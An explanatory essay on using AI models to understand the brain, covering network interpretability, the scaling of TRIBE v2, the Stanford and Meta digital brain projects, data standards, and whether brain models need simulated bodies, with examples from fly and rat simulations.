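The researchers then switched off the units that responded to one direction, and POYO+ got worse at recognizing that direction but stayed about as good at the others. They did the same with units linked to SST cells, one of two types of inhibitory neuron they studied. A classifier's accuracy at recognizing SST recordings from the network's activity fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while its accuracy for the other type, VIP cells, didn't change significantly. The SST accuracy didn't fall further because some units still carried information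 about both types.

These experiments are good evidence about what POYO+ uses, but weaker evidence about neurons. In this dataset a recording normally contains cells from a single genetic line, so the network might recognize SST recordings from something incidental, such as how many cells were visible. Freeman and colleagues report one result that suggests a biological explanation. VIP neurons respond more selectively to direction than SST neurons do, and in each of eight separately trained autoencoders, the units linked to VIP cells depended more strongly on direction than those linked to SST cells.

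*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution. If units from an untrained network can look as interpretable as units from a trained one, part of what researchers find must come from patterns in the input. Switching units off is a better test than interpreting them, because it shows whether the network depends on them.

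### How far interpretability has come

Zador argues in The Transmitter that AI is separating prediction from understanding. Researchers can reconnect the two by dissecting a network, but this gives them a second complicated system to explain besides the brain, and they often explain it by building another model. For example, Bertram and colleagues summarized a network with millions of units in a few geometric shapes, and an autoencoder used to study a network is itself a model of that network.

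Studying a network first can still be worthwhile, because a network is easier to model than a brain. Researchers can observe every part of it without noise, so they can check a simplified account of it exactly. But the account must then be tested in a brain, where it can fail even if it describes the network perfectly. The work on invariance in mice included both tests, while most of the other studies have completed only the first.

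Interpretability researchers have made progress with the first step. Serre and Pavlick describe small circuits that researchers have found inside language models, such as ones that continue a repeated sequence or suppress irrelevant input. Larger combinations of these circuits carry out arithmetic or recall facts. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Given the word "good", a model produces "bad" if they add the pattern for opposites and "bueno" if they add the one for Spanish. Each pattern works for many words.

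Serre and Pavlick derive a prediction about people from this. If the brain organizes concepts in a similar way, the difference between its activity for "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference between its activity for "hot" and "cold". Neuroscientists could test that with scans or electrodes. It is the sort of hypothesis that critics say AI models don't supply, and it would be useful even if false.

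These results explain only parts of a network. Explaining the whole three-billion-parameter language model inside TRIBE v2 would be much harder, but neuroscientists may not need to. A researcher who wants to know whether a brain region responds to the sound of a word or its meaning only has to find those two properties in the network and remove them one at a time, as Toneva's group did with word length. Researchers can then test the resulting hypothesis about the region in an experiment with real listeners.

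## Whether more data and larger models will be enough

Neuroscientists who expect the models to keep improving often cite "the bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 blog post by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton observed that over seventy years of AI, researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, Go or speech into their programs. Each time, general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook those programs. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' knowledge had mattered so little.

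An essay in The Transmitter applies the lesson to brain recordings. Neural activity depends on context and on a lifetime of learning, involves many neurons in many regions, and is partly random. An experimenter can't hold all the relevant variables constant, so a finding from one tightly controlled task may well not hold in another. The essay concludes that neuroscientists should train large general-purpose models on recordings from many species, brain regions and tasks instead of trying to avoid this complexity.

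Sutton also made the stronger claim that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". If that is true of brains, the short theories that Zador wants may not exist. But Sutton was describing what minds contain, and he recommended that programmers build in simple methods for learning it. An adult brain could likewise be too complex to describe and still have developed through a short set of learning rules. Some parts of the adult brain, such as the ring of head-direction cells, also have a short description.

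The analogy with AI is weakest on the supply of data. Sutton attributed the lesson to computation getting steadily cheaper, and programs for chess and Go could use that computation to generate as many practice games as they needed. An hour of brain recording still takes an hour of a volunteer's time, however fast computers become. The lesson is also only about performance, and a chess program that wins is a success by that measure even if nobody learns anything about chess from it.

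The Transmitter asked nine experts what large-scale AI could do for neuroscience, what stands in the way of an AlphaFold for the brain, and where scale stops helping. According to the essay, researchers disagree about how to pursue this approach and what insights it might yield.

### What different brains have in common

Nobody can collect enough data from a single brain, so the case for scale depends on combining recordings from many animals or people. The Transmitter's essay on neural foundation models explains why this can work, using experiments in which monkeys compared two stimuli presented one after the other. All the neurons in the prefrontal cortex took part in collective patterns of activity that carried information about both what a stimulus was and when it came, with no separate neurons for each. Similarly, the same neurons in the motor cortex seem to both prepare a movement and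 carry it out, using different patterns of activity.

In the simplest version of this idea, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of a few shared patterns:

activity of neuron *n* at time *t* = Σ *w*(*n*, *k*) × *z*(*k*, *t*)

Here *z*(*k*, *t*) is the strength of pattern *k* at time *t*, and *w*(*n*, *k*) is how much neuron *n* takes part in it. Suppose there are three patterns and researchers record 100 neurons. At each moment, they have 100 measurements to work out three unknown strengths, so a different sample of 100 neurons would do almost as well. If a second animal has the same patterns, its recordings also help to show how the patterns depend on the stimulus, which is the hard part. Researchers then only have to learn the second animal's 300 weights.

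Pooling brain recordings fails if their patterns of activity differ. These patterns tend to be similar in animals that perform the same movements or explore the same environment. Most successful models so far cover one brain region across similar tasks, or several related regions during one task. It is not yet known whether a single model can combine recordings of the whole brain during many kinds of behavior. A bigger dataset of people watching films might therefore do little to improve a model's predictions of brain activity in people solving puzzles.

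### What the scaling curve implies

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on different amounts of data from the four *Friends* viewers. They report that its encoding score rose log-linearly with the number of hours per person, "without any plateau". A log-linear curve has the form:

score = *a* + *b* × log₂(hours)

Each doubling of the hours adds the same amount, *b*. Going from 10 hours to 80 takes three doublings, so it adds 3*b*. Going from 80 to 640 also adds 3*b*, but it takes 560 extra hours instead of 70.

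According to *CONFORM NeurIPS Workshop*, scanning five people for 25 hours each could easily cost about $100,000, or $800 an hour. The table uses that hourly price and assumes each volunteer comes in for two hours a week.

| Hours per person | Gain in score | Extra hours | Extra cost per person | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 80 | 3*b* | 70 | $56,000 | 8 months |
| 80 to 640 | 3*b* | 560 | $448,000 | 5 years |
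| 640 to 5,120 | 3*b* | 4,480 | $3.6 million | 43 years |

The recordings stop at about 67 hours per person, so most of the table is extrapolation. The curve must also flatten at some point, because no score can exceed the noise ceiling. How soon more data would bring the model near the ceiling depends heavily on *b*. TRIBE v1 scored 0.31 at about 54 percent of its ceiling, which puts the ceiling near 0.57. If each doubling added 0.04, closing the gap would take roughly 6,000 hours per person. If each added 0.02, it would take about 550,000 hours, or more than 60 years of continuous scanning. (Both values of *b* are invented.)

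Returns can therefore diminish very quickly even when there is "no plateau." On a chart with a logarithmic axis, the curve looks like steady progress because it is a straight line.

The size of the AI network that supplies the features has a similar effect. In 2023 Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth predicted fMRI responses to stories using language models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. The score rose with the logarithm of the model's size, gaining around 2 percent with each doubling and about 15 percent over the whole range. Other factors matter too, since RABBiT predicted responses to speech better than the much larger TRIBE v2.

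In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) flattened scans of the cortex into videos, hid parts of them, and trained a network on 2,300 hours of recordings to fill in the gaps. Performance improved with the amount of data according to a power law, which means that each doubling of the data reduced the error by a fixed percentage. The result supports the view that models trained on brain data improve with more data as other AI models do. But the network predicts brain activity from other brain activity, so the result doesn't show how much a model that has only the film would gain from more data.

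### Better scores and better explanations

Even if accuracy kept rising, the model might not be converging on the brain's mechanism. In the orbit experiments by Liu and colleagues, the network that had learned ellipses predicted the planets' motion more accurately than the one that had learned forces.

In TRIBE v2, extra brain data can improve only the transformer and each person's final layer, because the networks that process the film are frozen. Some of the gain from more hours probably comes from better estimates of the final layer's weights, which give a more accurate map of where each volunteer's responses occur. Researchers could check this by plotting the same curve for the linear baseline. If it rose just as steeply, the extra data would mostly be improving the map.

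More data can sometimes lead to the right mechanism. In Genkin and Engel's simulations, a program given unlimited recordings recovered the true landscape behind a neuron's activity, but the program was able to represent that landscape. TRIBE v2 has no way to represent one brain region acting on another, so it couldn't learn such an influence however many films the volunteers watched.

Serre and Pavlick also object that scaling leaves out the constraints that evolution and development placed on brains. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and wire itself from roughly 20,000 genes. It also learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words in a language model's training set. A network in a data center has none of these limits and may arrive at solutions that no brain could use.

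Daniel Yamins, who helped start this line of research in 2014 and now works on Stanford's model, is more optimistic. In the interview with Weiler, Yamins said that the tasks brains face have few solutions. An AI system that performs a hard task well would then have to arrive at something like the brain's solution, much as unrelated animals have evolved similar eyes.

For years, vision networks that recognized objects more accurately also predicted neural activity better. But in 2023 Drew Linsley, Serre and colleagues reported that the most accurate networks had become worse at predicting recordings from the monkey inferior temporal cortex. This is evidence against the idea that better performance alone makes a network solve a task the way the brain does. It is weaker evidence against training on brain data, because brain recordings reflect the effects of evolution and development, and a model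 can learn those effects without going through either.

Yamins described the move to training directly on brain data as a step from a theoretical science to an empirical one, and pointed out that it loses a kind of explanation. When a network trained only to recognize objects turns out to resemble the visual cortex, the resemblance suggests that the cortex may be the way it is because it, too, is adapted to recognizing objects. The new model may fit the data better, but its fit doesn't suggest why the brain is the way it is, because the model was trained only to fit the recordings.

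### The new projects

The Stanford Digital Brain Project, which launched on 2 November 2026, is a large test of whether scale works. The Transmitter reports that the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, are funding it, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford declined to say how much.

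The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans ten campaigns, each adding another domain of mental function to the model. In the first, on natural scenes, the volunteers will do the tasks in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner and again in a helmet of magnetic sensors called OPM-MEG. The helmet lets people move more naturally than an older MEG machine does.

The total would be 31 times the 452 hours of fMRI that trained TRIBE v2, but only 140 hours per person, split between the two instruments. If fMRI takes half the time, each volunteer will spend about as long in the scanner as each of the *Friends* viewers did. TRIBE v2's curve shows the effect of more hours per person, so it can't be used to forecast the benefits of this project, which would come mainly from more people and more varied tasks. The team plans to measure its own scaling curves and compare the model with simpler baselines, which could supply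 some of the missing evidence.

The Transmitter notes that questions remain about the project's scientific utility and feasibility. Two instruments can manage the required 54 or so hours of recording a week for five years. Keeping the volunteers may be harder, since 140 hours means 70 two-hour visits. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reported on 11 November that the team was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit anyone.

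The most ambitious part of the plan is the institute's "super-resolution modeling hypothesis". It proposes that a model required to match the fMRI, the MEG and the volunteers' behavior simultaneously will predict brain activity in finer detail than either instrument can record. Its predictions might even rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

Combining brain scans with recordings that track timing rules out some explanations, because one that fits the scans may have the wrong timing. But if both instruments measure only the summed activity of two groups of neurons in the same cubic millimeter, a total of 10 could be 5 + 5 or 8 + 2, and more hours of recording would only measure the 10 more precisely. The model would have to estimate the split using what it had learned from other data. Researchers could test those estimates in epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their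 brains for medical reasons, and without such a test the extra detail would be guesswork.

The project's usefulness to doctors depends on another extrapolation, from recorded brain activity to the effects of intervening in the brain. Yamins told Chan that the team wants to know where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. He has in mind, for example, magnetic stimulation for depression, which doctors don't yet know how to aim. But the first campaign records people while they watch, listen and remember, and includes no stimulation. Yamins told Weiler that whether such a model will generalize to any given situation "remains to be seen".

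Meta is funding a separate project with a similar name. Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) announced a $15 million budget and nine research teams chosen from 58 applicants. Each team receives up to $500,000 to record people while they play games, solve problems and make decisions in a scanner. If all nine received the maximum and spent it on scanning at $800 an hour, they would collect about 5,600 hours. Games involve decisions and movement as well as perception, so these recordings should cover much that TRIBE v2's recordings of passive viewers left out. Both projects promise to share their data and models with other researchers.

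The Transmitter lists Neuralink with Meta and Stanford among the builders of brain models. Neuralink's implants record electrical activity directly, but only from a small patch of the brain in the few people who have one.

### Data that fit together

The nine teams funded by Meta will have to follow common protocols, because recordings from different laboratories often can't be combined as they are. The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* argues that shared standards did more than cleverer AI to make the first foundation models of the brain possible. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, which crystallographers had spent decades filling with results in a consistent form. The MICrONS consortium took about five years to build its dataset and planned from the start how to match the recordings to the anatomy.

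Many AI researchers expect scale to solve the problem. They think a model with enough varied data will learn to separate biology from differences in method, just as language models learned to handle messy text from the open web. The essay accepts that this can happen and already does for some genetic data from single cells. But it works only if the model has a record of how the methods differed, the datasets overlap, and the biological differences don't coincide with the differences in method.

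Suppose one hospital scans only people with depression, and another scans only healthy volunteers on a different machine. A difference between the two sets of scans could come from the illness or from the machines. Scanning ten times as many people at each hospital would measure the difference more precisely without showing where it came from. Scanning the same few people on both machines would be far more useful, because it would help separate the effect of the machines from that of the illness.

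Very small experimental details can matter. When researchers measure a neuron's voltage with a fluid-filled glass pipette, an extra voltage arises where that fluid meets the fluid around the cell, shifting the measurement by 10 to 15 millivolts. Some laboratories correct for this and others don't, and many don't report whether they did. The channels that produce a nerve pulse open within a narrow range of voltages, so a model fitted to uncorrected data could be wrong about when the neuron fires. Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues estimated the effects of such differences in method from thousands of published reports. Adjusting for these effects raised the accuracy of matching new recordings to known types of neuron from 48 to 81 percent.

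TRIBE v2 is a less convincing example than the essay suggests. D'Ascoli and colleagues used the Human Connectome Project only for testing and don't list the UK Biobank among their datasets, though the essay says the model was trained on both of these large collections of standardized scans. The slow drift in the scanner signal is a better argument for the essay's position, because the researchers removed it themselves instead of relying on the model to learn to ignore it.

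The essay's author founded a company that developed a data-management platform, and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is still persuasive, and the advocates of scale mostly agree with it. The essay on the bitter lesson also calls for standardized archives, along with shared computers and professional engineers. The two sides disagree mainly about old data. The recordings already on laboratory hard drives are valuable if a large model can work out unrecorded differences in method; otherwise, researchers will have to collect much of the data again. The US BRAIN Initiative, a federal research program, lists integrating its databases among its four priorities for the next decade, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*.

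### How the last big projects turned out

Neuroscientists have bet on big projects before. In August 2026 Mineault reread *The Future of the Brain*, a 2014 essay collection in which the leaders of several such projects described their plans.

The Allen Institute in Seattle promised atlases of the brain's cell types, their connections and their responses, and it delivered them with data that anyone can download. Mineault concludes that a project with a detailed roadmap, a budget and an organization behind it can generally reach its goals.

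The Human Brain Project, a European effort with more than 100 partner institutions and a budget of about a billion euros, planned to simulate rodent brains and eventually human ones. Its leader, Henry Markram, had told a TED audience in 2009 that a hologram of a simulated brain might speak to them in ten years. Markram lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building databases and software. Reviewers of one of its recent papers found the results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them.

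Mineault blames poor management, overpromising and the decision to rely on computation alone. The simulation needed details of neurons that nobody could measure at the time, and the project never intended to measure them. Matteo Carandini, another contributor to the book, had already objected that a vast simulation with every such detail was unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes.

The new projects avoid part of this mistake because they collect data on a large scale and fit their models to it. Stanford's also has a single institution in charge. But the Human Brain Project's history is a warning for advocates of data standards too. One of the leaders of its data infrastructure wrote the essay on standards, and even careful work to make data compatible didn't turn the simulation into an explanation.

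Mineault adds that forecasters are very bad at predicting exponential technology, so the projects of 2014 are a poor guide to how fast AI will improve. Those projects are more useful for judging what large teams can deliver on schedule. The Allen Institute succeeded in producing a catalogue of measurements, and Stanford's goal of 14,000 hours of recordings is similar. But Stanford's super-resolution model, like Markram's simulation, depends on details that the project's instruments can't measure.

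## Whether a model of the brain needs a body

The volunteers whose scans trained TRIBE v2 lay still while they watched and listened. Brunton and Mineault also debated whether that matters, or, as The Transmitter put it, whether understanding the brain requires modeling the body. People who appeal to embodiment may be making any of three claims:

- The body shapes what the brain computes.
- Recordings from people who only watch and listen can't reveal how it does so.
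- A model without a body therefore can't explain the brain.

Biologists have strong evidence that the body shapes the brain's computations. The other two claims need further assumptions, and some of the best recent work on how flies walk counts against the last one.

### How the body does part of the work

In a 2026 interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, Brunton said it was obvious to her that "the brain does not live in a jar". A brain has always controlled a specific body, with its own limbs, muscles and sensors. One of her examples was the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had its connectome, the map of its roughly 300 neurons and their connections, for decades, but they still don't understand how the worm works. Brunton's explanation is that much of the worm's computation bypasses those connections. Its neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals,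 and its soft body stretches as it pushes through soil, which sets off reflexes.

A body can do a lot without any help from neurons. The Transmitter's essay on embodiment describes a video of a recently dead trout that undulates in a current and then surges upstream toward a rock. The water swirling off the rock bends the trout's body in a way that drives it forward.

Something similar happens, less completely, when a person walks. Suppose the leg is a straight stick, 90 centimeters long, hanging from the hip. Once it leaves the ground, gravity alone would swing it from back to front in about 0.78 seconds, like a pendulum. To swing it in a different time, the muscles have to add a turning force, or torque:

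muscle torque = *I* × (ω₀² − ω²) × θ

Here θ is the leg's angle from the vertical and *I* is its resistance to turning. The natural rate of swing, ω₀, is π divided by 0.78 seconds, and ω is π divided by the time the swing takes. Gravity's share of the total torque is ω₀²/ω². If the swing takes 0.4 seconds, gravity supplies about a quarter of the torque, and if it takes 0.6 seconds, about 60 percent. At 0.78 seconds gravity supplies all of it, and in a slower swing the muscles would have to hold the leg back.

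The numbers are rough because a real leg bends at the knee. But they show why a neuroscientist can't work out a movement from the brain's commands alone. The same command would swing a longer leg differently, and at the right speed a leg can swing with almost no command.

The Transmitter's essay names biomechanics as one of three features of embodied intelligence, along with feedback and modularity. Feedback is everywhere in the brain. The relay station between the eye and the visual cortex, for example, gets most of its input from outside the retina, including from the visual cortex itself. Feedback also runs through the body, because moving changes what an animal senses next. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which presents the first adult fly connectome to unite the brain and the nerve cord, found many such loops. The cells that drive the fly's muscles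 and organs are influenced mainly by sensory cells in the same part of the body, and longer pathways link these local loops. Brunton told Carroll that people are very bad at predicting what circuits with feedback will do, which is one reason she wants to simulate them.

Modularity means that researchers can divide the nervous system at bottlenecks, where all the signals pass through one kind of cell. Only the retinal ganglion cells carry signals from the eye to the rest of the image-forming visual system, and motor neurons are the final route to the muscles. The essay recommends modeling the modules separately, at different levels of detail if necessary, and joining them later. This helps people who build simulated animals, but it also supports their critics, because if a bottleneck isolates the visual system well enough to model it separately, researchers can learn a good deal about vision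 without simulating a body.

### Simulated flies and rats

Researchers are closer to joining a nervous system to a body for the fruit fly than for any other animal. They have mapped the roughly 150,000 neurons in its brain and 22,000 in its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. They also have two detailed simulated bodies. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), one, NeuroMechFly, has 65 segments and 122 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements. The other has 67 segments and 102 degrees of freedom, and can also simulate the air around the wings and the grip of the feet.

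*The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, describes what each reproduced. In 2024 the second version of NeuroMechFly held its head steady while walking over rugged ground, tracked its position from its own movements, and navigated by sight and smell. The other body, which Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues introduced in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (2025), imitated recordings of real flies walking and flying. It used vision to steer through trenches and stay at the right height over bumps.

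Neither success shows how a fly's neurons control these movements. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an artificial network to control their fly, and NeuroMechFly's walking controller was largely designed by hand, with a trained network above it. But the NeuroMechFly team also ran a wiring-based model of the fly's visual system inside the walking body to estimate the neurons' activity as the fly walked. The simulated fly's movements determined what it saw, which a researcher would have to decide if using a model of neural activity alone.

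A study of rats gives stronger evidence that including a body can improve an account of neural activity. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues trained a network to make a simulated rat body copy the movements of real rats. The network's internal activity predicted recordings from the rats' motor cortex and striatum better than any measurements of the movements did. To copy a movement, the network had to compute the forces that would produce it in a body with a rat's weight and joints. The researchers concluded that the two brain regions may perform a similar calculation. Neural recordings and joint positions alone wouldn't have led to this conclusion, because neither includes the forces.

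*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) reports the related finding that networks which first learned basic reaching with a simulated body developed activity closer to that of the cortex. Both results are still matches between a network's activity and a brain's, and different mechanisms can produce the same match.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly. The announcement went viral. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published soon afterward, made more modest claims and called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

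The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the company Eon combined NeuroMechFly's body, a connectome of the fly brain and part of the fly's visual system. Eon joined them using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to earn a reward. According to Brunton, the company hadn't simulated the ventral nerve cord, which controls a fly's legs.

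Two weeks later, Brunton and colleagues responded with what they called a digital sphinx. They took the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, and fed it sensory signals from a simulated fly body. They trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the sphinx walked like a fly. Since a worm's nervous system can't contain instructions for walking on six legs, the trained network must have supplied them. Brunton told Carroll that a model can reproduce behavior faithfully without being faithful to the biology at all.

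Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said that researchers should check whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behavior. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might, if it were attached to the body the way Eon's was. He could not tell whether Eon's fly was more accurate than a random network, because the company hadn't published the details. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model instead.

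*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) also used reinforcement learning to make a fly connectome control a simulated body, so the body's movement could again come from the wiring or from the training.

Adding a body therefore doesn't solve the problem critics see in encoding scores. A flexible network can predict brain scans or move a realistic body without sharing the brain's mechanism. A body may even make the problem worse, because researchers must make more choices, such as how the muscles work and what to reward. Brunton admitted that her own lab had also relied on matching an animal's behavior, so the warning applies to her side of the debate too.

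### What wiring can explain without a body

One of Brunton's own best results came from a model without a body. With her colleague John Tuthill and their student Sarah Pugliese, she simulated the roughly 4,000 neurons that control a fly's front legs from the connectome, without any training. The simulation produced a rhythm in the motor neurons for the muscles that swing the leg forward and back. The team then deleted neurons one at a time, as long as the rhythm survived. Brunton would have been delighted with a few dozen neurons, but only three remained, two that excite other cells and one that inhibits them.

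The model also predicted that activating a previously unstudied neuron that runs down from the brain would make a leg tap back and forth. The team removed a fly's head, glued the fly to a stick and activated the neuron with a laser, and the leg tapped. At the time of the interview, the researchers hadn't yet tested the three rhythm neurons this way.

A model without a body was a reasonable choice for this question, because biologists have known since the 1910s that the central nervous system can generate such rhythms without relying only on limb reflexes.

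Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, tested how much the specific connections matter. They simulated the leg circuits of two male flies, with about 10,000 neurons each, and left the connection strengths as the connectomes gave them. They then compared each circuit with rewired versions that kept general properties, such as the number of connections, but scrambled which neurons they joined. To measure coordination, they checked whether opposing muscles took turns:

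coordination score = average over muscle pairs of *G* × (−correlation between extensor and flexor activity)

An extensor straightens a joint and a flexor bends it. *G* is 1 if the activity of both changes substantially and 0 otherwise. The score is positive if the two alternate and negative if they are active together.

In the first fly, the real circuit scored 0.31, and none of 40 rewired versions scored above 0.15. In the second, the real circuit scored 0.17, and the rewired versions scored at most 0.08. Rhythm depended much less on the exact wiring, and 19 of the 40 rewired versions of the first circuit could produce a stronger rhythm than the original. A rhythm in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the model has the right wiring, which is a reason to do the laser test of Brunton's three neurons.

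Guan and colleagues traced the coordination to an arrangement that the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago. Neurons that excite one muscle's motor neurons also inhibit the opposing muscle's motor neurons through an intermediate cell. The score fell below zero when the researchers swapped inputs between opposing muscles, but the circuits kept 81 to 96 percent of their score when inputs were swapped among motor neurons for the same muscle group.

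The researchers found this short, intelligible explanation of a mechanism without simulating a body, which counts against the claim that a model must have a body to explain anything about the brain. But they still needed some facts about the body to calculate the score, namely which muscle each motor neuron controls and which muscles oppose each other.

Their model also can't show how a fly recovers from a stumble, because its leg sensory neurons receive no signals from a leg. The Transmitter's essay proposes studying this by putting a simulated nervous system and body on uneven ground, and researchers have begun to connect the two. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) leaves the connectome untrained, which avoids the sphinx's main weakness. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineered actuators move the body, but that coordination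 needs stand-ins. If that holds up, the wiring may be enough to explain some behaviors but not others.

### What TRIBE v2 leaves out

d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that TRIBE v2 receives no information about touch, balance or smell. In principle, they could add each of these as another input, given recordings from people who were touched, tilted or exposed to odors. The passive-observer limitation is harder to fix, because the model doesn't represent the brain as "an active agent producing behavior".

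A film continues in the same way whatever the viewer does. Outside the scanner, events run in a loop:

brain activity → movement → new sensations → brain activity

TRIBE v2 models only the last step. Adding a simulated body to supply the others wouldn't be enough, because the brain can respond differently to the same sight when a person is acting. In 2010 Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker found that neurons in the mouse visual cortex responded more than twice as strongly to the same pattern when the mouse was running. People also feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves, which is why they can't tickle themselves, and brain scans show a weaker response in areas that process touch. TRIBE v2 wouldn't learn these effects from more hours of scans of people watching films.

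The MICrONS consortium's mouse model goes a little further, since its inputs include the animal's gaze, running and pupil size. The researchers measured these instead of simulating them, so a model can include some effects of the body without a virtual body. TRIBE v2's inputs don't even include the direction of a viewer's gaze.

Scans of passive viewers do reveal something about how the body shapes the brain, though. Nicholas Hedger and colleagues, whose work the TRIBE v2 paper cites, found maps of the body in the visual cortex of people watching films. Different parts of the visual cortex responded in step with the areas that process touch on different parts of the body. But passive recordings can't show what changes when a person acts. Meta is funding recordings of people playing games, which could show some of this, but people in a scanner can do little more than press buttons or move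 a joystick.

### Whether a model could learn the body from data

Defenders of models without bodies can reply that a large enough network would learn the body's effects for itself. The Transmitter's essay on neural foundation models grants that a network could, in principle, learn the transformations involved in sensing and acting from enough neural and behavioral data, but its writer suspects that this will be intractable in practice. Signals from the motor cortex pass through the spinal cord and the muscles to produce a movement, and what happens along the way depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps a lifetime of experience.

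The type of behavioral data also matters. Many laboratories track an animal's joints on video, but the brain moves joints by controlling muscles, and video doesn't show the forces involved. For example, a heavy leg needs more torque than a light one to follow the same path. A physics simulation calculates the relation between force and movement, so a network doesn't have to learn it from scarce recordings. This is a good argument for including a body in models of movement, but it has little bearing on a model of someone listening to a story.

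Some questions about perception and language seem answerable without modeling a body. A person paralyzed by an injury can still follow a conversation. Simulated limbs wouldn't have helped Oota and colleagues test whether a brain region responds to the sounds of words or to their meaning.

Brunton answers that reasoning developed on top of the machinery that evolved to control bodies. She told Carroll that understanding this machinery would therefore probably help explain the abilities built on it, though she warned that she was putting the point more strongly than she believed it. Evolutionary history is a reasonable guide to where to look, but Hodgkin and Huxley didn't need it to explain how a nerve fiber carries a pulse.

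Modeling a body also means deciding what to leave out. The Transmitter's essay on embodiment asks how urgent it is to connect a model of the bladder to a model of the striatum, and acknowledges that most published body models are still little more than skeletons. A rough body is probably better than none for studying walking, but for studying which brain regions respond to speech, it would mostly add assumptions that nobody could check with the available scans.

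Mineault isn't opposed to modeling bodies. In a 2024 paper on AI safety, Mineault and colleagues admired people's ability to explore safely and cope with unfamiliar conditions, and proposed, among other things, building robust sensory and motor systems by imitating bodies as well as brain data. Mineault's case in the program for the Washington session rests on shared data and prediction, which is compatible with adding a body later. Brunton wants a "digital twin" to include a nervous system, a body and a world to act in, and she too wants it to predict what circuits will do. In practice, then, they may disagree mostly about whether neuroscientists should first spend the next few years recording more brains or first build the bodies that would help them interpret the recordings.
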